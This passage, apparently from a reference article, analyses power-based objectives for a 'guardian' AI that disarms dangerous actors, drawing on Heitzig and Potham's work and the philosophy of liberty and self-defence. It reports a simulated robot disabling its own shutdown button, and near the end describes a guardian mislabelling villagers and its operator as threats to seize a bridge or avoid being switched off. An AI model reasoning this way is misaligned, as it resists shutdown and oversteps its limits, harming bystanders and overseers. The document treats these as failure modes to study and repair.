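Each person adds a term to the sum, and that term shrinks as their power grows. Because of the minus sign, a smaller sum gives a higher P. If ξ = 1 and a person can reach N goals with certainty, they add 1/N. Someone with one goal adds 1, someone with eight adds 0.125, and someone with 16 adds 0.0625.

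The 2026 paper derives this shape from a set of axioms. Four of them matter most for disarmament:

- **Anonymity.** P depends on how power is distributed, and not on who has it.
- **Inequality aversion.** Moving some bits of power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, as long as the stronger person does not end up the weaker of the two.
- **Limited trade-off.** Some losses to one person are too large for any gain to a second, equally powerful person to make up.
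- **Disempowerment focus.** Adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves P unchanged.

Inequality aversion and limited trade-off each lead to the same formula when combined with the remaining axioms, so a designer who accepts either one also gets the other. Disempowerment focus explains why very powerful people have almost no weight. A person's term in the sum can fall towards zero but not below it, and the term for someone with 1,000 goals is already 0.001.

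Because of that floor, the measure gives more weight to rescue than to enrichment. If an attack would cut ten neighbours from 8 goals to 2, preventing it keeps the sum from rising by 3.75. Giving the same neighbours unlimited power when nobody threatens them would lower the sum by at most 1.25. A guardian can therefore justify taking more from a target to prevent an attack than to make everyone else better off.

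The parameter ξ determines how well the measure protects a person's last choice. Corollary 4.1 of the 2026 paper concerns k + 1 people who each have 1 bit of power, enough to choose between two goals. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to the other k people can make up for reducing one person to 0 bits. This is because each person adds 2^(−ξ) before the change, so the total is at most 1. Afterwards, the total is more than 1, because the person with 0 bits adds 1 and the others still add something.

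The 2025 paper sets ξ = 1, which makes k equal to 1. Gains to two other people can then justify taking someone's last choice, but a gain to only one can never do so. For example, three people with two goals each add 1.5 to the sum. If one of them falls to a single goal and the other two rise to five each, the three together add 1.4, and this lower sum counts as an improvement under the measure.

### The example under three measures

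To judge an action, the AI also has to combine P across future moments and across the different ways that events could turn out. Long-term power L does both:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^t · 2^(−η·P at time t))^ρ]

The sum runs over future times t, γᵣ discounts later ones, and E averages over possible futures. A higher η makes the AI more averse to uneven power over time, and a higher ρ makes it more averse to uncertainty.

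The calculations below are original to this reference. They use one later moment, by which the attack has either happened or not, and set ξ, η and ρ to 1. The guardian then maximizes L by minimizing the expected sum of 1/N over the target and its ten neighbours.

If the guardian waits and no attack comes, the sum is 1/16 + 10/8 = 1.3125. An attack raises it to 1/16 + 10/2 = 5.0625, so the expected sum from waiting is 1.3125 + 3.75p, where p is the probability of an attack. Closing the plant gives 1/8 + 10/8 = 1.375, which is lower than the expected sum from waiting when p is above 0.0625/3.75, or about 1.67%.

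The table compares this result with net option counting and with a plain sum of everyone's bits. It also includes two harsher forms of disarmament, which leave the target with a single goal.

| Change in the target's goals | Net option count | Plain sum of bits | Inequality-averse measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 8 (closing the plant) | 13.3% | 5% | 1.67% |
| 16 to 1 | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 to 1 | 1.67% | 5% | 13.3% |

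An option count falls by the number of goals the target loses. A sum of bits depends on the proportion lost, so halving someone's goals always lowers the sum by 1 bit, whether they had 16 or 2. The inequality-averse measure depends mostly on how little the target has left. Falling from 16 goals to 8 leaves the target no worse off than its neighbours, who would fall to 2 in an attack. Falling from 2 goals to 1 removes the target's last choice and lowers the measure eight times as much.

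The two measures differ more when the target is very powerful. If closing the plant took its owner from 1,024 goals to 512, a net option count would never allow it, because an attack would take only 60 options from the neighbours. The inequality-averse measure would allow it if the risk of an attack were 0.03%. Critics of concentrated power may find that reasonable, but it also means the measure gives almost no protection to what large states and companies own beyond their rivals' holdings, even if they use it peacefully.

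Raising ξ doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the guardian more reluctant to remove all of the target's options but less reluctant to remove only some of them.

| ξ | 16 goals to 8 | 16 goals to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 81% |
| 4 | 0.04% | never |

At ξ = 1, the gains of ten neighbours easily outweigh the target's last choice, because Corollary 4.1 protects that choice against only one other person's gains. Protecting it against ten people's gains requires a ξ of about 3.5.

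Aversion to uncertainty also lowers the thresholds, because closing the plant removes the uncertainty. If the guardian simply averaged P over possible futures, its threshold for closing the plant would be 3.4% instead of 1.67%. Raising ρ to 2 lowers the threshold to 0.7%.

### Choosing softly between close alternatives

Heitzig and Potham have the AI choose actions at random, with a higher probability for actions that score better on L. A parameter βᵣ controls how strongly it favours the better ones. They do not want the AI to maximize L fully, because the measure probably misses some aspects of power and the AI's model of the world will contain errors. According to the abstract for Heitzig's talk at the GSAI Seminar (2025), a series on AI with safety guarantees, an AI that fully maximized L would be "guaranteed" (in the abstract's own quotation marks) not to disempower humanity, relative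 to its world model and this definition of power. That guarantee covers humanity as a whole, so it would not stop a guardian from disempowering a particular target.

Soft choice works badly when a serious wrong to one person barely changes the total. Suppose the guardian can only close the plant or wait, and there is no risk of attack. The sums are 1.375 and 1.3125, so waiting is slightly better. With βᵣ = 5, the guardian closes the harmless plant 44% of the time. With βᵣ = 50, it still does so 9% of the time, and a value that high removes much of the caution that soft choice was meant to provide.

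The value of 5 comes from the simulation in the 2025 paper. In all five training runs, a robot with this objective learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move aside so that a human could pass. There was only one human, so the robot never had to trade one person's power against another's.

### Who is in the sum

The sum includes individual humans but not rival AIs, so the penalty for shutting one down counts only what its users and owners lose. This suits a guardian meant mainly to stop dangerous AI. Attainable utility preservation, by contrast, can penalize the same shutdown because of what the guardian gains.

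The objective also has no term for the guardian's own power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such an AI might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. They also expect it to protect itself when people depend on it. In their simulation, a robot that raised one person's power from 90 bits to 100 usually disabled the button that would destroy it. It kept its pause button working only if the chance of a pause at each opportunity was below about 1 in 11. A guardian that believes it is holding off many attacks would rate its own help highly and so have more reason to disable the pause button.

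The target in the example is a single actor, but a militia or a company consists of many people. If closing the plant cut the goals of 20 members from 16 each to 8, the loss would be 1.25 and the break-even 33%. With 60 members, the break-even would be 100%. The sum has no term for the organisation itself, although Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could also measure the collective power of groups.

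### Judging capacity instead of intent

So far we have taken p as given. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the AI works out what people would do under each goal they might have, without forming beliefs about what any particular person wants. When it estimates one person's capabilities, it averages everyone else's behaviour over all their possible goals. The risk of attack therefore depends on what the plant's owner could want, and the AI would estimate the same risk from a pacifist and a warlord with identical plants.

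Suppose that only one of the target's 16 goals would lead it to attack. Averaging over the goals with equal weight puts p at 1/16, or 6.25%, which is above the 1.67% threshold, so the guardian closes the plant and those of all other owners in a similar position. Of the 1,010 plants in the earlier example, only ten have owners who will attack. Closing all 1,010 adds 63.1 to the sum through the owners' losses and prevents attacks that would have added 37.5, so by the guardian's own measure the world is worse off than if it had done nothing.

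If the guardian can identify suspects, the inequality-averse measure's low threshold allows many false alarms. In the earlier case with 109 suspects, each has an 8% chance of being an attacker. That is too low to justify acting under net option counting, but it is nearly five times what the inequality-averse measure requires. Under that measure, the guardian would close 100 harmless plants to stop nine attacks.

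Heitzig and Potham ignore people's actual goals because those goals change, behaviour does not reveal them uniquely, and an AI that is wrong about them may do a great deal of damage by acting on its mistake. An attacker can also hide its intentions from a guardian more easily than it can hide a factory. These reasons justify treating intent as uncertain, but the equal weighting goes further and ignores the evidence of intent that the guardian does have.

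Some of that evidence can enter through the model of human behaviour, which can include habits and social norms. If a norm stops 99% of the people whose goals would be served by an attack, the risk falls from 6.25% to 0.06% and the plant stays open. The model can also let behaviour depend on circumstances, such as whether this owner has attacked before. The behaviour model then contains the judgement of intent, and a mistake there has the same effect as a wrong estimate of p. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour.

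They also suggest letting the AI learn which goals a person is likely to have and weight them accordingly. That would help to separate the pacifist from the warlord, but the same weights go into the measure of the target's own power. The more the target wants to use its weapons, the greater its measured loss when the guardian removes them, and this loss counts against disarmament. Suppose the guardian learns that there is a 90% chance that the target wants something that needs the plant. Closing the plant then reduces the target's effective number of goals from 16 to 1.6 instead of 8, and the break-even rises from 1.67% to 15%. The disarmament still goes ahead if the risk has also risen to 90%.

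The list of possible goals is another weak point. Heitzig and Potham note that a list may divide some goals into many more variations than others. If someone describes the eight uses of the plant as two broad goals, the target's count falls from 10 goals to 8, and the break-even is 0.67%. If someone divides the same uses into 80 fine variations, the count falls from 88 to 8, and the break-even is 3%. Net option counting is even more sensitive. Its threshold is 3.3% in the first case and is never reached in the second. Heitzig and Potham propose treating every state of the world model as a possible goal. The designer then no longer chooses the list, but the result depends on how finely the model divides the world.

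Judging by capacity makes sense before anyone has built the plant. Heitzig and Potham expect, without having proved it, that their AI would be even less willing to give people the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves. In the example, if a person with 8 goals asks for a plant that would give them 16, the guardian refuses when the risk of attack is above 1.67%, the same threshold as for closing an existing plant. Many people would accept a refusal to supply nerve-agent equipment as a precaution but want better evidence before a factory is shut down.

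### Taking power from the strong without a threat

Inequality aversion gives the guardian a reason to weaken strong actors even when p is zero. Suppose a peaceful company has 64 options and a smaller one has 8, and the guardian could move equipment between them to leave them with 32 and 16. The total number of options falls from 72 to 48, and the total in bits stays at 9. But the sum of 1/N falls from 0.141 to 0.094, so the measure favours the transfer. It would still favour the transfer if the larger company lost 32 options and the smaller one gained only two, for a total of 42.

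This follows directly from the axiom of inequality aversion. Heitzig and Potham list redistribution among the likely effects of their objective and say it isn't clear that it is undesirable, since it happens only when it raises aggregate human power. Their argument is better suited to an AI that hands out new resources, which they expect it to split equally in most cases, because nobody loses anything they already had. A peaceful company does lose something when an AI takes away half of what it can do, but the formula treats both cases the same way.

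Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights. That idea supports protecting a person's last few choices, but it does not explain why the company with 8 goals, which is in no danger of losing its last choice, should have a claim on the company with 64. The formula sets no level of power above which people count as having enough.

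A designer can weaken the incentive by lowering ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the ranking of outcomes approaches that of a plain sum of bits, which ranks 64 and 8 goals equally with 32 and 16. The plain sum also raises the threshold for closing the plant to 5%. But it removes the special protection for people with very little, which is the measure's main advantage over counting bits.

Redistribution also makes a guardian's decision to disarm an actor depend less on whether that actor is dangerous. If some of the strong company's 64 goals depend on defensive weapons, the guardian has a reason to remove those weapons before it has any evidence of a threat. A small and doubtful risk could then be enough to decide many cases. Outside observers would find it hard to tell whether the guardian disarmed an actor because it was dangerous or because it was strong.

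### Power over other people

A weapon matters largely because of what it allows its owner to do to others. Heitzig and Potham state that they did not investigate people's ability to influence others' power. *A mathematical theory of power* (2024) distinguishes this "power over" from "power to", the ability to do things. It cites a definition by the economist Samuel Bowles that gives a sufficient condition: A has power over B if A can use or threaten sanctions to change B's actions in A's own interest, while B cannot do the same to A.

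The target in the example may never need to attack. Suppose it threatens its neighbours, and each gives up four of its eight goals. If the AI's behaviour model includes what the target would do to anyone who disobeyed, the neighbours' capabilities for those four goals fall and the sum rises by 1.25. Closing the plant to end the coercion would then break even at a 5% risk. A model that included only actual attacks would show no loss.

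Successful threats can also add to the target's own power, since obedient neighbours put more goals within its reach. The measure treats those goals like any others. A target that doubles its goals to 32 through coercion has a term of 1/32 in the sum, so each goal it loses counts for less than before. Inequality aversion helps here because it lowers the penalty for disarming a coercive actor as its dominance grows. An option count would raise the penalty instead, because it would penalize the guardian for every goal the target had gained by intimidation.

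Weapons can also protect their owner. Once its plant is closed, the target might be attacked by its neighbours and left with one goal instead of 8. Each percentage point of that risk adds 0.00875 to the loss from closing the plant. The break-even rises from 1.67% to 4% if the risk of such an attack is 10%, and to 13.3% if the risk is 50%. The original calculation left this out because it assumed that the neighbours were harmless.

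One side can lose power without the other gaining it, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the general point that several parties can lose control at the same time. If the attempt to close the plant provokes the attack it was meant to prevent, the target loses its plant and the neighbours can no longer achieve most of their goals. Given this possibility, the guardian should act only if the risk from waiting is at least 1.67 percentage points higher than the risk of provoking an attack.

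A sufficiently good world model could represent all these reactions, and the formula would then include them unchanged. Heitzig and Potham say that studying them will take game theory and empirical work on how people with limited rationality behave. Until then, the 1.67% break-even applies to a target whose only influence over its neighbours is a single possible attack.

### Using the measure as a limit

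Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that individual power, empowerment or goal revelation (how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal) is by itself a safe objective for an AI. One alternative that Heitzig and Potham offer is to use aggregate power as a constraint. The AI works on a task that people give it, and an action is permissible only if it satisfies

E[2^(−L after the action)] ≤ 2^(−η·P now) / (1 − γᵣ)

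The right-hand side is the value of keeping today's aggregate power unchanged, so the AI may not take actions expected to lower it. A guardian under this constraint would have no motive of its own to move equipment from the company with 64 goals to the one with 8.

In the one-moment example, an action passes if it leaves the expected sum at or below today's 1.3125. Closing the plant gives 1.375 and fails. Waiting gives 1.3125 + 3.75p, so it also fails if there is any risk. Heitzig and Potham warn that such constraints may leave the AI with no permissible action, and a guardian facing a threat is likely to be in that position.

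The guardian could pass the test by combining the closure with compensation, which would not have to go to the target. Giving five of the neighbours one extra goal each would lower the sum to 1.306. Replacing the fertiliser line, so that the target kept 11 of its goals, would leave the sum at 1.341 and would fail the test unless somebody else gained as well.

A more practical constraint would compare the closure with the expected result of waiting. The guardian could then close the plant at any risk above 1.67%, but only if someone had given it the task. It would again do nothing by default, and much of the responsibility would fall on whoever sets the task. An operator who wanted to weaken the peaceful company with 64 goals could order the transfer to its smaller rival, and the constraint would allow it, because the transfer raises aggregate power.

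## The view that dangerous options or actors should not count

A measure that treats all options alike counts a militia's ability to poison a town as an option worth preserving. Many people would say that this ability deserves no protection, and that a guardian which removes it takes nothing the militia was entitled to keep. A designer can build that judgement into a penalty by giving such losses zero weight.

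The designer can give no weight either to certain options, such as releasing a pathogen, no matter who holds them, or to certain actors, so that nothing they lose counts. These two rules lead a guardian to behave very differently, but they are easy to confuse because both seem to imply that a terrorist's losses don't matter.

### What each zero does to the score

The goal side effect score can express both proposals because it has a separate weight for each goal-agent pair. Of the target's 16 goals in the running example, five are weapon uses of the plant, three are civil uses of it, and eight don't involve it.

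| Plan | Every goal weighted 1 | Weapon uses weighted 0 | Target weighted 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the weapon equipment | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Close the whole plant | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Destroy everything the target can do | 16 | 11 | 0 |

If weapon uses count as zero, removing the weapon equipment incurs no penalty, so even a very heavy penalty weight can't stop the guardian from doing it. This fixes the main problem with penalising disarmament in full, which is that the guardian does nothing even when an attack is certain. Closing the whole plant still incurs a penalty of 3 for the lost civil uses. If options saved for the neighbours can offset that penalty, closing the plant breaks even at an attack probability of 3/60, or 5%, compared with 13.3% when weapon uses count.

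If the target counts for zero, all three plans score the same, so the score does not keep the harm in proportion to the danger. The guardian has no reason to prefer a plan that leaves the target its fertiliser line, or its homes and clinics, and will take whichever plan is quickest.

Klassen and colleagues allow the weights to be any real numbers, so a designer could make them negative. At −1 per weapon use, removing the equipment would score −5. But a guardian would then have an incentive to disarm people whatever its task. While delivering food, for example, it could improve its score by making a detour to wreck somebody's rifle.

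Philosophers who try to measure freedom have had similar trouble with negative numbers. Hillel Steiner, a political philosopher, imagined a person who is free to do two acts valued at 10 and 8, while other people prevent her from doing a third valued at −9. If they stop preventing her, she gains a freedom but her total goes down. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996), a review first published in a philosophy journal, argues that jumping out of a third-floor window may be worth −9, but having the option to jump is worth roughly zero. The option might even have positive value if threatening to jump would strengthen her position in a negotiation. Matthew Kramer also avoids the paradox by treating each freedom as either valuable or not valuable, and never as harmful. Carter (2022), in *Freedom Without Trimmings*, argues that this causes other conceptual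 problems.

A weight of zero suits the option of jumping out of a window because the person who jumps is the one who gets hurt. A nerve agent hurts other people, and its owner may want it for its bargaining value. Giving it a weight of zero means deciding to disregard what it is worth to its owner, and that decision needs a justification.

A designer who disregards dangerous options also needs to describe carefully what is being disregarded. Suppose one of the five weapon uses is to deter an invasion. That goal is respectable, and only the means is objectionable. Klassen and colleagues' second score, the policy side effect score, suits this case. It gives a weight to each pair of a goal and a particular way of reaching it, and adds up the weights of the pairs that a plan blocks. After the robot truck in their example has cleaned up some of its oil, the raccoon can still get to the fountain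 but not by its original path, so this score is 2 while the goal side effect score is 1. A designer could use the policy score to give zero weight to deterring invaders with nerve agent and full weight to deterring them with a border force. If the target has no border force, closing the plant makes the goal itself unreachable, and a designer who cares about that loss should keep a weight on the goal as well.

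### Coercion that protects freedom

The best-known argument that force can serve freedom comes from Immanuel Kant. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he starts from the idea that everyone has an innate right to freedom. An act is wrong if it hinders other people's freedom under laws that apply to everyone alike. Coercion also hinders freedom, but coercion that stops a wrong removes an obstacle to freedom and so is consistent with it. Kant calls this "a hindering of a hindrance to freedom" (quoted in *Kant's Justification of State Authority and Its Limits*). He has in mind physically preventing an act rather than threatening to punish it, and disarmament is a form of physical prevention.

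On this argument, the guardian owes the target no compensation for taking away the nerve agent, since the target was never entitled to use it on the neighbours. That supports giving the weapon use zero weight, but not ignoring the target's other losses, because Kant's claim covers only "a certain use of freedom", the wrongful one. Burning the target's crops, for example, does not prevent a wrongful use of freedom. If the guardian can only stop the weapon by taking reactor vessels that also make fertiliser, the loss of the fertiliser must be justified separately.

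Kant also holds that only the head of state may rightfully coerce people within a civil society. In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) reads him as arguing that public authorities must have powers that private persons lack. A guardian acting for a government within its borders might therefore rely on Kant's argument, but one that a company runs on its own behalf could not. The argument helps less where no common authority governs the parties. Kant held that individuals in that position have a duty to create one.

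A related tradition, going back to John Locke, distinguishes liberty from licence. Bader's *Liberty and justice* makes the distinction precise with three categories. A person is free to do something if they have no duty not to do it and nobody violates their rights by preventing it. They are unfree to do it if somebody violates their rights by preventing it. If they have a duty not to do it, they are "not-free", because the act was never part of their liberty, so preventing a killing spree, for example, takes no liberty from the would-be killer.

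Zero weights for dangerous options match this third category almost exactly, and they have the same problem. We can't say which acts are licence until we know who has a right to do what. Bader concedes that liberty defined this way can't do fundamental justificatory work, because it is derived from rights. Similarly, a designer who sets a weight to zero has already concluded that the target has no right to the plant's weapon uses, and the zero is no evidence for that conclusion. If two hostile states each think that only they may hold nuclear weapons, each can write a list on which disarming the other incurs no penalty.

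Bader also relies on the claim that if it is right to stop someone from doing something, it is right to remove the opportunity to do it. This is plausible when removing the opportunity removes no others, as with a vial of nerve agent that has no other use. It is much less plausible when other opportunities would be lost too. For example, it is right to stop a driver from running over a pedestrian, but that doesn't make it right to confiscate every car.

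### Liberty as control over things

Steiner's theory of freedom seems at first to make disarmament easy to justify. He holds that a person is unfree to do something only if another person's act makes it impossible, and he analyses freedom as the possession of physical things, including those a person would have if they chose to act. Since one person's control of a thing excludes everyone else's, he concludes that the total amount of liberty never changes, only its distribution does.

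If he is right, a guardian that seizes the plant doesn't reduce total liberty, because whoever controls the plant afterwards gains the uses that the target loses. A penalty on the total loss of options would then always be zero, for disarmament and conquest alike, so a designer could learn nothing from it about either. The dispute would be over who has the right to control the plant.

Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, answers that question with a set of rights that can never conflict. Rights avoid conflict only if each one covers distinct things, so rights that can be described only by a purpose or an intended result may conflict. He derives all rights from a right to equal freedom, which gives people ownership of themselves and a claim to an equal share of the value of natural resources. Attacking the neighbours would violate their ownership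 of their bodies, but merely owning the plant does not. The theory therefore supports stopping an attack more than it supports removing a capacity.

A list of excluded options works better if it names things that an inspector can find and count, such as "equipment for filling shells with nerve agent", than if it names a purpose, such as "activities that threaten peace", because a guardian could fit almost anything under that purpose.

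The claim that total liberty never changes is hard to accept. Steiner defended it by comparing us with the ancient Athenians, who could not fetch a beer from a refrigerator. We can, but he argued that this doesn't make us freer, because our neighbours prevent us from taking beer from theirs. Simmonds (1995), in *The Analytical Foundations of Justice*, replied that the Athenians couldn't take that beer either. Steiner says they were not unfree to take it because nobody was preventing them, but Simmonds objected that this assumes what Steiner needs to show. Carter also rejects the claim. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), he says that the total can rise or fall with the property rules, with scarcity, and with people's willingness to cooperate. An attack like the one in the running example, which takes 60 options from the neighbours and gives the target none, is possible only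 if Carter is right that the total can change.

### Measuring freedom without judging it

Carter gives the strongest reason for leaving dangerous options in the count. He thinks freedom has "non-specific value", which means it is worth having in addition to the value of its particular uses. If so, it matters how much freedom a person has overall, and the measure of that amount can't depend on how good each option is. A measure that gives better options higher scores only measures the value of the options, so calling it a measure of freedom adds nothing.

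An option-preserving penalty protects a wide range of goals because its designers don't trust themselves, or the AI, to know which ones matter. Weighting options by their judged value brings back some of the judgement the designers were trying to avoid. Giving zero weight to releasing smallpox takes very little judgement, because almost everyone agrees about it, but giving zero weight to "extremist publishing" would take a great deal.

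Carter favours the greatest freedom that everyone can have equally, subject to other moral considerations, and does not conclude that people should keep every freedom they have. He also accepts that measuring the value of particular options is useful for other purposes. He would say that a disarmed militia has lost some freedom and would justify the loss on other grounds, whereas Bader would say that the militia never had that freedom. Both can endorse the same disarmament, but Carter's approach records what the guardian took, so someone can later ask whether it took too much. Bader's approach omits the weapon uses from the record, which does no harm if they were classified correctly but hides the mistake if they were not.

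### Liability to defensive harm

Unlike the argument so far, which has been about options, the case for discounting an actor's losses comes from the ethics of self-defence. Its central idea is liability. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, calls a person liable to be killed if they have acted in such a way that killing them would neither wrong them nor violate their rights. He adds that much of what he says also applies to lesser harms, such as losing a factory.

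Harming someone who is only liable to harm has to serve a purpose, whereas if someone deserves harm, there is a reason to harm them even when it does nobody any good. Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable, and McMahan compares three accounts.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's rights-based account holds that a person is liable to defensive harm if they will violate someone's right unless stopped, even if they can't help it. In her example, a villain pushes a man off a cliff, and the man will crush you when he lands. On this account, you may kill him to save yourself. On the culpability account, people are liable only if they are to blame for the threat.

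McMahan defends a third account, on which a person is liable if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm through an action that is not objectively justified. On this account, a person can be liable without being blameworthy. McMahan describes a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. The driver isn't to blame, but he chose to operate a heavy machine for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk, so it is fairer for him to bear the harm than for the pedestrian. McMahan contrasts him with a man who is about to press a button on his phone, unaware that a villain has wired it to a bomb. Phone calls don't normally endanger anyone, so this man isn't responsible for the threat and isn't liable.

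Applied to the owners of chemical plants, the three accounts come apart as follows.

| Owner of the plant | Rights-based | Culpability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is about to attack the neighbours | liable | liable | liable |
| Runs a hazardous plant carefully, but a freak fault is about to release poison | liable | not liable | liable |
| Is about to switch on the office lights, which a saboteur has wired to a poison valve | liable | not liable | not liable |
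| Owns the equipment and will never misuse it | not liable | not liable | not liable |

Victor Tadros argues in *Duty and Liability* (2012) that requiring responsibility is too restrictive. Michael Walzer, whose view Seth Lazar discusses in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, holds that people in war lose the protection of their right to life when they become a threat to others' lives, which makes combatants on both sides legitimate targets. A guardian that zeroed actors on Walzer's criterion would also have to zero the neighbours' soldiers once they took up arms in self-defence.

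### Whether possession is enough

An owner who threatens nobody is not liable under any of the accounts (last row of the table). The hard cases lie between that owner and one who is about to attack. McMahan asks about a man who would kill if he could, one who intends to kill in the future but hasn't started preparing, and one who intends to kill only if certain conditions arise. He calls these questions crucial to the ethics of preventive defence but does not answer them. He says he doesn't know where to draw a principled line once liability no longer depends on an actual threat.

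A guardian will mostly deal with cases of this kind, since it is supposed to act before the attack. The last of McMahan's questions describes nuclear deterrence fairly well. A state that would use its weapons only if invaded has a conditional intention, and the condition may never be met.

His careful driver suggests a partial answer for some capacities. Keeping a stock of live pathogen endangers people even if its owner means well, because it could leak or be stolen. If it began to leak, the laboratory's owners would be liable in the way the driver is, and a guardian could destroy the stock without wronging them. Before anything has gone wrong, they are more like a driver whose car is still on the road. Other people can insist on inspections and safety rules, and may be able to ban the activity, but those restrictions don't depend on the owners having lost any rights. The case for liability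 is weaker still for owners of fertiliser equipment that would take several months to convert.

Possessing the pathogen is therefore a poor reason, by itself, for a penalty to set an actor's weight to zero. It may be a good reason to exclude the option of releasing the pathogen, because doing so doesn't require deciding whether the owner is guilty of anything.

### Necessity and proportionality

Even an owner who is certainly liable keeps more protection than a weight of zero provides. In *Duty and Liability*, Tadros lists the conditions for liability to be killed that McMahan set out in a later book. The person must be responsible for a threat that would wrongfully harm someone, and killing them must be a necessary and proportionate way to avert it. McMahan's 2005 account makes liability a matter of degree. The more responsible and blameworthy a person is for the threat, the more harm others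 may do to them. If the pedestrian could save herself by accepting a minor injury and inflicting one on the careful driver, she might wrong him by killing him instead.

These limits depend on what else the guardian could have done. Suppose the target is about to attack and removing the weapon equipment would prevent it. The target is liable to lose those five uses. It isn't liable to lose the fertiliser line as well, because closing that line does nothing more to prevent the attack, so closing the whole plant should carry a penalty of 3. If the same vessels serve both purposes and closing the plant is the only way to stop the attack, the target may be liable to lose all 8 uses. The weight on the fertiliser line should be 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second, but under the goal side effect score the designer must fix each weight before the AI compares plans.

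With positive weights, the score already covers part of this, because choosing the lowest-scoring plan that works is one way of respecting necessity. This only helps as long as the target's losses add to the score.

Giving the actor's losses zero weight also removes any limit on the purpose of the harm. McMahan worries about this when he asks whether a person could be liable to harm without posing an actual threat. If so, he sees no stable line between using that person to block another attacker's shot and killing them for organ transplants. A guardian that gives the militia's losses no weight could, without penalty, dismantle the militia's hospital for spare parts or hand its farmland to a peaceful neighbour, even though neither would make anyone safer.

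Bystanders need separate treatment, because a disarmament can be justified and still wrong them. McMahan imagines a bomber pilot in a just war whose attack on a military facility will kill civilians in a neutral country nearby. The attack is justified, but the civilians have done nothing to make themselves liable. McMahan thinks the civilians may shoot the pilot down in self-defense, and that the pilot may defend himself against them. The farmers who lose their fertiliser when the guardian closes the plant are in a similar but milder position. Their losses should count in full, however dangerous the plant's owner is.

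### The problem of identification

A guardian can't observe liability, only evidence of it, and most of the 59 owners it suspected in the earlier example were harmless. If 10 of 1,000 actors are dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the chance that a flagged actor is dangerous is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15.4%

The figure is low because harmless actors are so common. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.9% would raise the figure only to about 50%, and reaching 95% would require a false-alarm rate of roughly 1 in 2,100. Checking the flagged actors with a second detector of the same quality would raise it to 77%, but would miss one more attacker. That estimate assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is probably false if they rely on the same intelligence files.

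If the guardian gives every flagged actor a weight of zero, it can take all 16 goals from each of the roughly 50 harmless actors among them, about 800 options in total, and the score is still 0. Excluding only weapon uses limits the damage considerably. Removing the weapon equipment from the same 50 actors takes away 250 weapon uses without penalty, but every civil use still counts.

A more careful designer would discount an actor's losses by the probability that the actor is liable. If attackers get a weight of 0 and harmless actors a weight of 1, a flagged actor with a 15% chance of being an attacker gets an expected weight of about 0.85. The counted loss from closing the plant then falls from 8 to 6.8. It would fall to zero only if the designer treated the 15% chance as a certainty. The break-even probability in the running example falls from 13.3% to 11.8%, because the expected loss is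 now 8(1 − p) and the neighbours' expected saving is still 60p. So even if the philosophical case for discounting attackers' losses is entirely correct, it should change very little when the guardian is unsure who the attackers are.

The literature on self-defence also has examples of people mistaking someone harmless for a threat. McMahan describes a man whose car breaks down and who knocks at a stranger's door for help. The frightened resident mistakes him for his twin, an escaped murderer, and attacks him with a knife. In an example from Otsuka, you reach out to shake a foreign dignitary's hand while someone projects a realistic hologram of a pistol onto your hand, and the dignitary draws a real pistol. The resident and the dignitary both have reasonable beliefs, but each is about to kill an innocent person.

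On McMahan's account, the resident is the one who is liable. A guardian that moves against one of the 50 harmless owners is in the same position as the resident, so the owner may resist. The people who deployed the guardian can be morally responsible, whether or not an AI can be. Like the careful driver, they set a powerful machine moving while knowing its error rate, but his risk was tiny, whereas most of the actors they disarm will be harmless. McMahan also holds that nobody may defend themselves against harm to which they are liable, so a harmless owner has a right to resist and a real attacker does not. The two may look the same from outside, so the guardian will find it hard to learn from resistance.

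### When a label removes the cost

These errors were unintentional, but a weight that depends on a label also gives the guardian an incentive to mislabel actors. The guardian gains most from mislabeling actors who aren't dangerous but are in its way.

Suppose the guardian has to carry the weapon equipment out over a village's bridge. Seizing the bridge would take 6 options from the villagers, while waiting a week for another route would reduce the guardian's reward by 2 points. If the villagers' options have full weight, the guardian waits. If it labels the villagers a threat, on the grounds that their refusal prolongs the danger, their loss counts as 0 instead of 6 and it seizes the bridge.

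The guardian can learn to label too many actors as threats without anyone programming it to lie. If it both assigns the labels and chooses the plan, and training rewards it for the final score, a version that overlabels will tend to score higher than one that labels accurately. Occasional human checks would discourage this only where the checkers could tell false labels from accurate ones, and the evidence against a suspected attacker is often ambiguous.

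The most consequential obstacle is whoever can switch the guardian off. An operator who stops a disarmament halfway leaves the neighbours exposed, so an AI could argue that the operator is a threat. Kant's formula could even be used to support this argument, since someone who obstructs the hindering of a hindrance to freedom is hindering freedom too. His rule that only the head of state may coerce prevents everyone from reasoning this way, and a guardian would need an equivalent rule.

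### Three repairs

The simplest way to weaken the incentive is to exclude options but never actors. Calling the villagers dangerous then gains the guardian nothing, because crossing a bridge is not a use of a weapon and so still counts. The guardian could still try to relabel the bridge as a supply route for the plant, and some claims like this will be plausible because so much equipment is dual-use. But it would need a separate claim for each of the six options it wants to take, and each claim would be about a physical thing that somebody can inspect. An operator's off switch would be particularly hard to describe as a weapon.

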